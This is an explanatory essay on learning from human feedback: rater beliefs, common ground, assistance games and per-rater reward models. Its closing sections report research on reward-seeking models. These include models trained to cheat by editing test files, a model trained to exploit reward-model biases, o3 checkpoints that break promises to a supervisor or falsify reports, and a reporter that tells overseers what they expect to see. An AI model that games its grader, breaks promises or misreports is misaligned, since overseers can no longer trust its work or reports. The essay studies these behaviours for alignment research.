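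One of their examples concerns a security flaw, illustrated here with made-up scores. A rater examines a valid program, misses its security flaw and gives it 1. If the rater notices no security flaw in any other program either, the scores don't show how much the rater minds such flaws, and a return function that rewards them would fit equally well. But if another program differs only in that the rater spots the flaw, and it gets −4, the flaw must be worth −5 to the rater. The learner can then conclude that the first program is also worth −4, despite its score of 1.

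The learner can correct a rater's mistake using the same rater's other scores. Lang and Forré prove that this works for any sequence whose true features are a weighted sum of the features the rater believed were present in the examples. But the learner has to know that the first program contains a flaw and that the rater missed it. If a developer has a tool that can find such flaws, it might be better to give it to the rater.

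It is also hard to know exactly which features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré relax this requirement. They say one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the other allows. A broad model could cover many possible raters. If it covers the true model and leaves no ambiguity, any feature values that match the feedback give the right return, even if the learner never finds out which features the rater uses.

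The disadvantage is that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. With 10,000 features instead of four, the learner needs feedback on many more kinds of example, or other knowledge about which values are plausible.

A linear translation from the broad model's features to the rater's is enough for covering if it works for both the true features and the ones the rater believes in. Sparse autoencoders already perform a similar translation on a language model's internal activity. Lang and Forré therefore tentatively propose building covering models from large pretrained models, and leave the testing to others.

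### Beliefs about what the agent can do

A rater can see everything an agent did and still be wrong about what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road inland. A rater who sees the car drive the cliff road safely may prefer that route because it was faster. If the trained car steers less accurately than the rater expects, it will learn to take the cliff road and will sometimes fall off.

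In their preference model, raters judge each action by how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour from that point, given what they believe about the agent's abilities. Leaving aside a scale factor and discounting, which gives later steps less weight,

P(path 1 preferred to path 2) = σ( A_belief(path 1) − A_belief(path 2) )

where A_belief adds up these advantages along a path. Suppose a risky path leads to a fork where one turn is worth 1 and the other −1, while a safe path is worth 0. A rater who thinks the agent will take the right turn 90% of the time values the risky path at 0.8. If the agent takes it only 30% of the time, the path is really worth −0.4.

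Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead raters to give the most useful preferences for training this particular agent. If a rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, then

J ≥ J* − δ / (1 − γ)

where J is the trained policy's average return, J* is what it would have been with ideal beliefs and γ is the discount factor. With δ at 1 and γ at 0.9, the loss can be at most 10. The proof assumes noiseless preferences over single steps, a separate entry for each state and a policy that follows every preference. It also assumes in effect that the ideal beliefs are accurate about what the trained agent can achieve.

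When there are several mistakes, the simplest version of the bound uses the largest δ. A tighter version weights each mistake by how often the agent visits the state where it occurs. If the discounted share of visits to that state is 2%, the maximum loss in the example falls from 10 to 0.2. This suggests that developers should worry most about raters' mistaken beliefs in situations the agent often meets.

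A simulation on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs gave mixed support. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and the simulated rater assumed a rate that could be wrong. Correct beliefs gave the highest average return at three of the four rates tested. When the agent made no random moves, the return was 7.92 with correct beliefs and 3.47 with a rater who expected random moves half the time. When the agent did move randomly half the time, the return was −7.36 with correct beliefs and −8.45 with a rater who overestimated the agent. At a rate of 10%, however, the return was higher with a rater who assumed the agent made no random moves than with correct beliefs (3.11 against 1.47).

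The researchers also tested whether beliefs about an agent affect people's preferences. They assigned 259 recruits to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks and balancing the groups, 138 participants remained, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

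Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues describe the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we draw one participant at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

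People's written comments on the skills the car needed were also more negative after the crash video, which suggests their beliefs about the car had changed. But watching a crash might also make people value caution more, whatever they think of this car. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show the crash and tell some participants they will be rating a different, more capable car.

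### Can a learner know what raters believe?

All of these methods need information about raters' beliefs, and choices alone can't provide it. Three raters could each value a silent log at 0.6 and an error message at −1. The first thinks that silence means success 80% of the time and values success at 1. The second thinks it means success only half the time but values success at 2.2. The third knows that the installation failed and doesn't mind a failure that produces no error message. All three make the same choices, but only the first two would be angry to discover a hidden failure.

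Armstrong and Mindermann made a general version of this objection in 2018. As Lang and colleagues summarise it, a learner can't infer both what people value and how they choose without further assumptions. Lang and colleagues also cite Skalse and Abate (2022), who showed that a wrong assumption about how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they value. A detailed model of raters could therefore do more harm than a simple one if its details are wrong.

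As a partial reply, Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B causes an at most proportional error in the inferred return. However, the constant of proportionality can be large. In the NumPy example, suppose the rater assigns a probability of 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.85. The learner then values NumPy at 4.5/0.85, or about 5.3, instead of 5. If the rater assigns 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.05, the estimate is 0.5/0.05, or 10. The same error in the belief distorts the estimate far more when the rater thought the possibility unlikely. The theorem also assumes that the learner already has a nearly correct B, which has to come from something other than the choices.

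Another approach is to give raters better evidence, so that the learner has less to infer. Raters could inspect the computer after some installations instead of relying on the log. In the simplified example, inspection would reveal directly that a hidden failure is worth −1, and the learner could then use B to work out that success is worth 1. Inspections take more effort than comparisons based on the log, but a few of them can resolve an ambiguity that would remain however many of those comparisons raters made.

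Without B, developers would need many more inspections. Suppose raters compare hidden failures with visible ones in the version where a hidden failure is worth −2. They prefer the hidden failure 80% of the time if they see only the logs and 27% of the time if they inspect the computer. A standard reward model fitted to the combined data would score hidden failures above visible ones until raters inspected about 57% of the pairs.

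Raters' beliefs about the agent's ability are easier to correct. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the agent's known limitations and, between rounds of training, showing them examples of its current behaviour. The examples have to be representative, because a developer who left out the failures could steer the ratings. Up-to-date examples would also help the log reader whose 80% estimate was right at first but became wrong as the agent learned to hide failures.

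Raters could also ask the agent what it did, but this helps only if the agent answers truthfully. In 2024, Lang and colleagues wrote that getting a model to reveal what it knows in this way was an unsolved problem.

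## Learners that are given an explicit model of the other party

Lang and colleagues' belief matrix gives a learning procedure information about the person whose feedback it uses. Designers can also give the learner itself a model of what a listener will understand, what a user is trying to build or what a particular rater prefers. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people need a model of each other to agree on what words mean, and their evidence suggests where such a model would be worth adding to a learner.

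### Do people need common ground?

The philosopher David Lewis (1969) treated words as solutions to coordination problems. It doesn't matter which sound means "cup", as long as speakers and listeners settle on the same one. *Establishing conventional communication systems* (Barr, 2004) summarises the theory as holding that such conventions rest on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the convention, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The psychologist Herbert Clark applied the idea to conversation. He and Marshall argued that a phrase like "the movie playing at the Roxy" is guaranteed to work only when it relies on common ground, the beliefs that two people share and know they share.

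*From Partners to Populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2022) reviews the best-known evidence for this view, a naming game by Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992). A speaker repeatedly describes the same odd figures to a listener. In games like this, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can shrink to "martini" within three to six repetitions. After six rounds, the experimenters replaced the listener with a newcomer, and speakers went back to long descriptions before shortening them again. A speaker who used one vocabulary for everybody would have kept using the short labels.

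Barr's simulations support the opposite view. His agents were "egocentric" and had no common knowledge of the community's habits, yet they could establish and maintain a shared system of signals. In simulations of this kind, one agent chooses a signal for a meaning, another interprets it, and they adjust according to whether the exchange succeeded. Barr's agents converged most reliably and efficiently when they used information from their own exchanges instead of information about the whole system.

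A simpler rule than Barr's shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of a large community uses signal A and the rest uses B. Everyone remembers which signals the last three people they met used and copies the majority, without representing what anyone else knows. The chance that at least two of three people use A is 65%, so that becomes A's new share. Repeating the step raises it to 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and then 99.8%.

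A simulation can show that common knowledge isn't necessary, but not that people do without it. Barr cites an experiment by Garrod and Doherty (1994), in which players described positions in a maze to a series of partners. Ways of describing positions spread to nearly the whole group. Nobody had told the players that their partners came from one community, but they may have guessed. Pickering and Garrod later explained this kind of alignment mainly by priming, the tendency to reuse words and structures one has just heard.

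Keysar and colleagues found in 2003 that listeners often ignore common ground even when they have it. Their listeners considered objects that the speaker clearly didn't know about, even when they thought the speaker had a false belief about what those objects were. But other experiments that Barr reviews found that common ground partly constrains how people speak and listen.

Keysar also argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* that many experimental results fit a simpler theory. He said a proper test should keep the shared information constant and vary only whether people know they share it. Replacing the listener with a newcomer doesn't do this, because the newcomer hasn't heard the label "martini". The speaker could also be following a rule such as "describe things fully to strangers", much as an ape might follow a behaviour rule. A stricter test would use two listeners who had both learned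 the label, and let the speaker know this about only one of them.

It is still disputed whether learners need an explicit model of the other party. Moore (2012), in *Imitation and conventional communication*, argues that infants can learn linguistic conventions by imitation, and that accounts in Lewis's tradition overstate what taking part in a convention requires. But feedback-only simulations usually give each agent a single vocabulary to use with every partner, so they can't explain why speakers change their descriptions when the listener changes. Hawkins and colleagues propose a compromise in which a speaker keeps separate expectations for each partner and a general one for the community. Experience with one partner mostly updates the expectations for that partner, and the general expectation changes slowly.

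A drawing game by Fay and colleagues (2010) fits this account. People in groups of eight played with each other member in turn. At first they started afresh with each new partner, but with later partners their opening drawings increasingly resembled the ones they had already settled on. Only four groups took part. The effort of thinking about other people also seems to matter. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), players of a treasure game watched another character roughly when inferring its goals would save more effort than it took.

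### Speakers with a model of their listener

Engineers can add or remove a listener model at will, which makes the comparison cleaner than with people. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, trained a speaker with a 200-word vocabulary to describe a photograph so that a listener could pick it out from others. The speaker scored a point for a correct choice and lost one for a wrong choice. Meanwhile, an internal listener model learned to predict what the real listener would choose. The speaker generated several candidate descriptions and used the one with the highest value of

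P_listener(target | u)^w · P_speaker(u)

where u is a description and w sets how much the listener model counts. The table shows how often the real listener chose correctly, for speakers that had practised with easy or with confusingly similar alternatives.

| Listener model | Easy practice | Hard practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 81% |
| Learned but unused (w = 0) | 85% | 83% |
| Equal weight (w = 1) | 88% | 85% |
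| Dominant (w = 1,000) | 88% | 88% |
| Exact copy of the real listener, dominant | 89% | 87% |

After easy practice, the best learned model added seven points of accuracy, but four of them appeared even when the speaker never used the model to choose its words, so those four must have come from other changes to the speaker. Liu and colleagues conclude that the listener model clearly helps only when it dominates the choice of words, although their accuracy figures also show gains of two or three points at equal weight. The learned model did about as well as the exact copy of the listener, so a better listener model would have helped little.

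This speaker had the same listener throughout. In *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021) tested a speaker with new listeners. They built 120 artificial listeners, each with a vocabulary of 5,000 words divided unevenly among ten languages, so that one might know mostly Greek and another mostly Lithuanian. The speaker played 20 games with an unfamiliar listener, choosing from up to 50 descriptions of each picture, five per language. Its model of the listener had been trained on many other listeners so that it could adapt from very few examples. During the session, the speaker briefly trained this model on the exchanges so far, then used it to pick the description most likely to work.

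| Speaker | Listener picks the right picture out of ten |
|---|---|
| No listener model | 37.4% |
| Fixed model of a listener from training | 42.8% |
| Model that adapts to the new listener | 58.2% |
| Exact copy of the new listener | 91.2% |

A model of some other listener added about five points, and the adaptive model added 15 more. Some of those 15 may have come from practice with a wide range of listeners rather than from adaptation during the session. But the model's predictions of what the listener would do improved significantly over the games, so it was adapting. The gap between its score and 91.2% also shows how much it failed to learn about each listener in 20 games.

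The advantage vanished in one version of a second task, in which the speaker guided a listener through household chores. Instructions ranged from a single summary of the chore to separate commands for each action, and the speaker weighed the chance of success against length:

score(m) = P(right action | m, past exchanges) · exp(−κ · C(m))

Here m is an instruction, C(m) is its cost and κ sets how much brevity counts. The speaker beat one that chose instructions at random when κ was 0, 1 or 2, but not significantly when it was 10, because the penalty for detail was then too large for anything the speaker learned about its listener to affect what it said. The four levels of detail have costs of 2, 4, 8 and 16, so with κ at 10, an instruction one level more detailed than the summary would have to be exp(20), or about 485 million, times as likely to succeed before the speaker chose it.

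### Corrections as evidence about a goal

A listener model predicts what someone will understand. An assistance game gives the learner uncertainty about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game for two players, a person and a robot, who receive exactly the same reward. Both aim to maximise

E[ Σ γᵗ · R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; g) ]

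where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the person's and robot's actions, γ is the discount factor and g is what the person wants. The person knows g, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.

Everything the person does is therefore evidence. After seeing an action a in state s, the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(g | a, s) ∝ P(g) · P(a | s, g)

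The last factor models the person by giving the chance that someone who wanted g would act this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for what the person wants. This makes the game much easier to solve than a general game between two partners with different information, though it can still be very hard.

Suppose an assistant helping to build a house has made a wall four blocks high. It assigns a 70% probability to the person wanting four blocks and 30% to three. The person then breaks one block in the top row. Someone who wanted four would do this by accident 2% of the time, and someone who wanted three would do it 50% of the time. The probability that the person wants three is now 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.014), or 91%, so the assistant should remove the rest of the row. A thumbs-down for placing that one block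 would lower the score for placing it, but wouldn't by itself imply anything about the others.

The game also gives the person a reason to teach. In one of the researchers' examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 of either or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, and the robot initially considers every split of value equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that the person clearly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a robot that assumes people always do what is best for the immediate task will misread someone who is trying to teach it.

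For years, researchers solved only small games of this kind, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to building houses in a version of the computer game Minecraft, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person has a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Each correct block earns one point, and each wrong block loses one.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, alongside a simulated builder built none of the house at first, and 7% after the researchers adjusted its reward and training. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. One part of its network predicts the blueprint from what the builder has done so far, and another predicts the builder's next action. A search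 procedure then uses both predictions to simulate what would follow from each possible move. This assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training.

The researchers also had to choose how to simulate the builder. Builders that only maximised reward predicted real people's actions poorly and finished 99–100% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. A builder that only imitated recordings of people predicted their actions well but finished 41%, because its small mistakes accumulated. A builder that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and seemed to produce the best assistants. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people.

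Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that learned to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. Participants noticed that it learned from corrections, for example by removing several wrong blocks after they broke one or two. The comparison didn't include RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply because moves are difficult to judge in isolation.

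AssistanceZero's training program had each blueprint and could reward progress towards it, but a chatbot's developers have no such blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing many descriptions of tasks, then having one language model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed the task. This would remove the reward for fooling the user, but the assistant could still learn to exploit the judge.

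### A reward model with a setting for each rater

A pooled reward model gives a response the same score whoever is rating it. A per-rater reward model adds a variable z, usually a short list of numbers, that stands for the rater. The score becomes r(x, y, z), and the rest of the network is common to all raters. Given a few of a new rater's comparisons, the developer can infer z in the same way that an assistant infers a goal:

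P(z | comparisons) ∝ P(z) · Π σ( r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z) )

P(z) describes how common each kind of rater is, and Π multiplies the Bradley–Terry probabilities of all the rater's choices. Developers can adjust z by gradient descent while keeping the network fixed, or train a second network to output z from the comparisons.

A made-up example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and all raters are equally likely to choose the kind they prefer. The table shows how often the best possible predictor would be right about a new rater's next choice.

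| How often raters choose their preferred kind | Pooled model | After one comparison | After three | Preference known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| 80% | 56% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 60% | 52% | 52% | 53% | 60% |

Three comparisons recover nearly all of the possible improvement when raters are consistent, but almost none when raters choose their preferred kind only 60% of the time. The middle row may be the most realistic, because the raters in that row would repeat their own verdicts 68% of the time, the same rate as in the small three-day experiment.

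These figures assume that the developer already knows what kinds of rater exist. Learning this requires several labels from each of many raters, with an identifier linking each label to its rater. The model can also misjudge a new rater who is unlike anyone in the data. For example, someone might want short recipes but long medical answers. If their first two comparisons were both about recipes, the model would assign a 99% probability to their preferring short answers everywhere.

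Learning a variable z for each rater is a form of verdict prediction. A reviewer who can't run code and another who simply loves comments could make the same choices and get the same z. Giving the first reviewer an interpreter should change the prediction for that reviewer, but z contains no information about this. Modelling each rater separately avoids the compromises of pooling raters, but it treats a rater's mistakes as preferences.

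### When the learner reports what it has understood

In all these methods the learner models the person, but a person who teaches also needs a model of the learner. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) have the teacher choose which pairs of examples to show, which can be much faster than having the learner ask questions. Suppose a rater accepts answers of up to 30 lines, and the learner knows only that the limit is somewhere between 1 and 100. A learner that asks yes-or-no questions needs up to seven. A teacher who knows the limit can convey it with one pair, an acceptable answer of 30 lines and an unacceptable one of 31.

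The teacher's advantage depends on knowing what the learner has already learned. If several people teach in turn, each may repeat what another has covered. Mirenzi and Admoni measure this gap in bits and prove, for a simplified learner and noiseless teaching, that

b ≥ b_T − D

where b_T is how much the teacher expects a pair to convey, b is how much it really conveys and D is how far the teacher's picture of the learner is out of date. If a teacher expects to convey two bits but a colleague has already taught two, the guaranteed gain is zero.

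The remedy is an understanding statement, in which the learner shows the teacher an ordered pair that reflects something it has learned. A simple version summarises the learner's average belief. A more elaborate one estimates what the teacher thinks the learner knows, then picks the true statement that would most correct the teacher's belief. In one of the paper's examples, the elaborate statement removes the whole two-bit gap, while the simple one removes 0.68 bits.

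In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of features in the reward. With 20 features, the measured rates give these totals for reaching the target accuracy:

| Who chooses the examples | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| Learner | 32 |
| Teachers with no statements | 22 |
| Teachers with statements aimed at their errors | 19 |
| Teachers who always know what the learner knows | 16 |

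Statements aimed at the teachers' errors recovered about half of the six rounds lost to out-of-date knowledge. Statements of the average belief helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more. The learner gave one statement for every two rounds of teaching, so it used about ten statements to save three rounds. Whether this saves people any time depends on how quickly they can read the statements.

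Mirenzi and Admoni also ran a study in which 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. A hidden simulated teacher took every other turn. The robot ended closer to the correct preferences with targeted statements than with none or with simple ones, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the differences within participants). During the participants' own turns, the robot improved more with targeted statements than with none, but not significantly more than with simple ones.

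### What a model of the other party saves and costs

A separate model of a familiar rater adds little once that rater has given plenty of labels, because a reward model fitted to that person's choices alone will learn their preferences. Liu and colleagues' speaker, which practised with one listener throughout, gained at most seven points from a listener model. AssistanceZero had a much larger lead over PPO, also with a familiar simulated builder, but the builder wanted a different house in each episode, so the assistant always had something new to infer about it.

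The main advantage should therefore come with new raters, and the evidence mostly supports this. The adaptive speaker did far better with unfamiliar listeners than one with a fixed listener model, and AssistanceZero helped people it had never trained with. However, these experiments omit an important comparison with a pooled model trained further on the same few labels from the new rater. They also don't measure how many labels each method would need to reach the same quality with a real rater. The artificial listeners differed as much as speakers of different languages do, and most raters probably have more in common. If 95% of raters preferred short answers and followed that preference 90% of the time, a pooled model would already predict 86% of choices, and knowing each rater's preference would raise this only to 90%.

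The computation needed to model the other party ranges from trivial to prohibitive. A per-rater variable adds a few numbers to a reward model. Zhu and colleagues' speaker took five training steps on the exchanges so far and compared up to 50 descriptions. Training AssistanceZero required searching through simulated futures. The number of ways a person and an assistant could coordinate grows exponentially. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each party, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies.

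*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for repeated games in which the person's preference can change each round. Over many rounds, these methods earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an assistant can do better on structured problems such as houses.

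Their assistant can learn how to respond to each of the person's actions from reward alone, without a model of the person. This works if the person follows an algorithm that plans for both of them and rarely changes its plan. The assistant is therefore closer to Barr's agents than to Clark's speakers, but the person has to do the hard part of the coordination.

An inaccurate model of the other party can still help. The fixed model of the wrong listener beat no model, and teachers with out-of-date knowledge beat a learner that chose its own questions. An inaccurate model is more dangerous when the learner draws broad conclusions from one action or assumes the wrong belief matrix. In the wall example, suppose the person breaks a block by accident 30% of the time, but the assistant assumes 2%. The correct probability that the person wants a lower wall is then 42%, but the assistant calculates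 91%. If nine blocks remain in the top row, it expects to gain about 7.5 points by removing them, when the true expectation is a loss of 1.5. An assistant that responded only to the broken block would have left the other nine in place.

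## Whether trained models act on beliefs about their grader

A policy trained only on scores has no built-in model of its grader. But it might learn one, because predicting what the grader will reward helps on almost every task, while a habit helps only where graders happen to reward it.

A model might practise in 1,000 coding environments, each with a scoring program that checks something different, such as speed, output format or a particular set of tests. If the model learns a separate habit for each environment, and each habit takes 50 attempts, it needs 50,000 attempts and must learn another habit for every new environment. A model that looks for signs of what the program checks, and acts on them, can do well in a new environment on its first attempt.

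Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, that tracking the grader reliably gets high scores under almost any scoring rule. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect what it does. High scores alone don't make a model reward-seeking, since, as Turner argued, a policy can get them without representing reward. The definition covers models that seek approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

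Reward-seeking may also be hard to train away. Developers usually correct a misplaced goal by adding training cases in which it leads to a low score. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Developers can expose this by moving the coin. They can't do the same for a model that aims at the score itself, because it scores as well as a model that shares their aims when the grader rewards what they want, and higher when the grader rewards something else.

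The argument assumes that the model can work out what the grader rewards. This is easy if the grader is a test suite in the next folder, but much harder if it applies dozens of criteria written separately for each task. In the harder case, doing the task well may be the simplest way to score highly. The argument also assumes that the model knows enough about its training to represent a grader.

### The human simulator

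Christiano and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The reporter trains on answers from people who watch the footage.

One kind of reporter, the direct translator, answers from the system's own representation of the diamond. Another, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that answer. The two agree as long as the footage is accurate. If a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

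The people who label the footage also answer yes, so the human simulator gets the better score. If 2% of the training examples contain such a trick, the human simulator can match every label, while the direct translator matches 98%. Collecting more labels from people watching the same footage doesn't help, just as hiring more reviewers who can't run code doesn't reveal the bug in the median function. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that need a lot of computation, and described cases where these might fail.

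The human simulator is a pure case of perspective modelling, because it works out the verdict from what the person can see. But it was a thought experiment, and it depended on people supplying the labels. If a test suite gives the score instead, a model only needs to predict which programs will pass.

### Biases that training never rewarded

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can learn a general rule about pleasing its graders. They first trained a model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the five biases it had not been trained to exploit.

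Separate habits wouldn't produce this result, but the single rule "do what reward models favour" covers all 52 biases once the model has learned from the documents what they are.

Marks and colleagues designed the training to produce a hidden objective of this kind, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. Documents that repeatedly mention recipes and chocolate together may also make chocolate more likely in recipes, regardless of who the documents say likes it. To separate the effect of a belief from the effect of repeated mentions, an experimenter needs documents that mention the same things but describe opposite preferences.

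### Why one belief isn't enough

Højmark and colleagues used documents of this kind to change what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though the grader's preference were a fact. They did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise the prompt as a test.

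Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards Python code for building lists with list comprehensions, a compact syntax, instead of for-loops, which add one item at a time. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have concluded that users want comprehensions and be trying to help them. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer.

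In early trials, the team trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Models in these trials changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom they were trying to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, adds that the training might simply have made comprehensions more likely to come to mind.

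The solution was to set the grader against another authority. One copy of a model trained on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is how often a copy uses style f, G is the grader and D is the other authority. The subscripts show what each prefers, with ¬f for the opposite style. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other authority, and zero if it writes the same way whatever either prefers.

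The experiment used three pairs of coding styles: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. It compared the grader with users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and fictional EU law, which served as a control. The researchers wrote about 4,600 documents for each combination of authority and preference, keeping the total length of each set almost exactly the same. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models responded, because a model could otherwise have imitated those responses.

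To average over styles, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), with logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Measuring changes in odds rather than percentage points keeps a style that is already very common from looking insensitive to the model's beliefs about its grader. A rise from 98% to 99.5% is only 1.5 percentage points, but it roughly quadruples the odds, as does a rise from 50% to 80%.

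### Models with known preferences

The researchers first tested the measure on models whose preferences they had chosen. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. For example, in the comparison between the grader and users, the copy trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap on comprehensions.

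The user-pleasing copy was a partial exception, leaning slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original model had leaned further that way, and that training moved it towards users on all four sets. This copy had also learned its preference least well. When they asked it directly whom it was trying to please, it named users 82% of the time, whereas the grader-pleasing copy named the grader 99% of the time. The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the result.

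These copies were also easy cases, because the researchers had rewritten the reasoning in the training examples to openly express a wish to please one authority. A stricter test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the average grader gap on comprehensions, in percentage points, for these models and their originals.

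| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents didn't mention editing test files, and a narrow habit of doing so wouldn't affect whether a model builds lists with comprehensions or loops. Redwood's researchers separately had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in the table.

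In the comparison between the grader and users alone, the gpt-oss-120b cheater had a gap of 83 points, about the same as the copy researchers deliberately trained to please the grader. The table covers only one style on one set of tasks. Across the others, the gap was generally larger after the cheating training, with exceptions for Kimi K2.5.

### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning aimed at improving its capabilities, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 copies, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three pairs of styles and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

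On average, the late checkpoint sided with the grader over users, leadership and EU law more than the early one did. The researchers put the probability of a real increase at more than 99.9% for each of the three comparisons. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems but doubtful on a set of ordinary programming exercises.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the documents described situations where a rule prevented an AI agent from finishing a task. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing anyway, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. The models were then given a coding task they could complete only with a certain editing tool, but to get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how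 often they broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 runs.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The beliefs changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. If believing that the grader rewards completion never makes a model more likely to keep its promise, then at the late checkpoint the model would break the promise with either belief in 9% of runs, keep it with either in 13%, and choose based on the belief in the other 78%. At the early checkpoint, it would keep the promise with either belief in 60% of runs.

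The same pattern appeared in a second task, where a model could avoid a penalty by falsifying a report. As in the proposed test with reviewer panels K and M, both copies of each checkpoint received the same prompts, so a convention can't explain the difference, with or without cues.

### Salience and the other authority

The documents also had unintended effects. At the early checkpoint, both copies broke the promise less often than the model had before the extra training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who wanted it according to the documents.

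A simple formula shows how much of a problem this is. Let a stand for everything that affects both copies equally, including salience, g for the pull of the grader's preference and d for the pull of the leadership's. The log-odds of breaking the promise are then

a + g − d when the grader rewards completion, and a − g + d when it rewards honesty

The difference between them is 2(g − d), so salience that affects both copies equally cancels out. But the difference could have widened because the grader's preference came to matter more or because the leadership's came to matter less.

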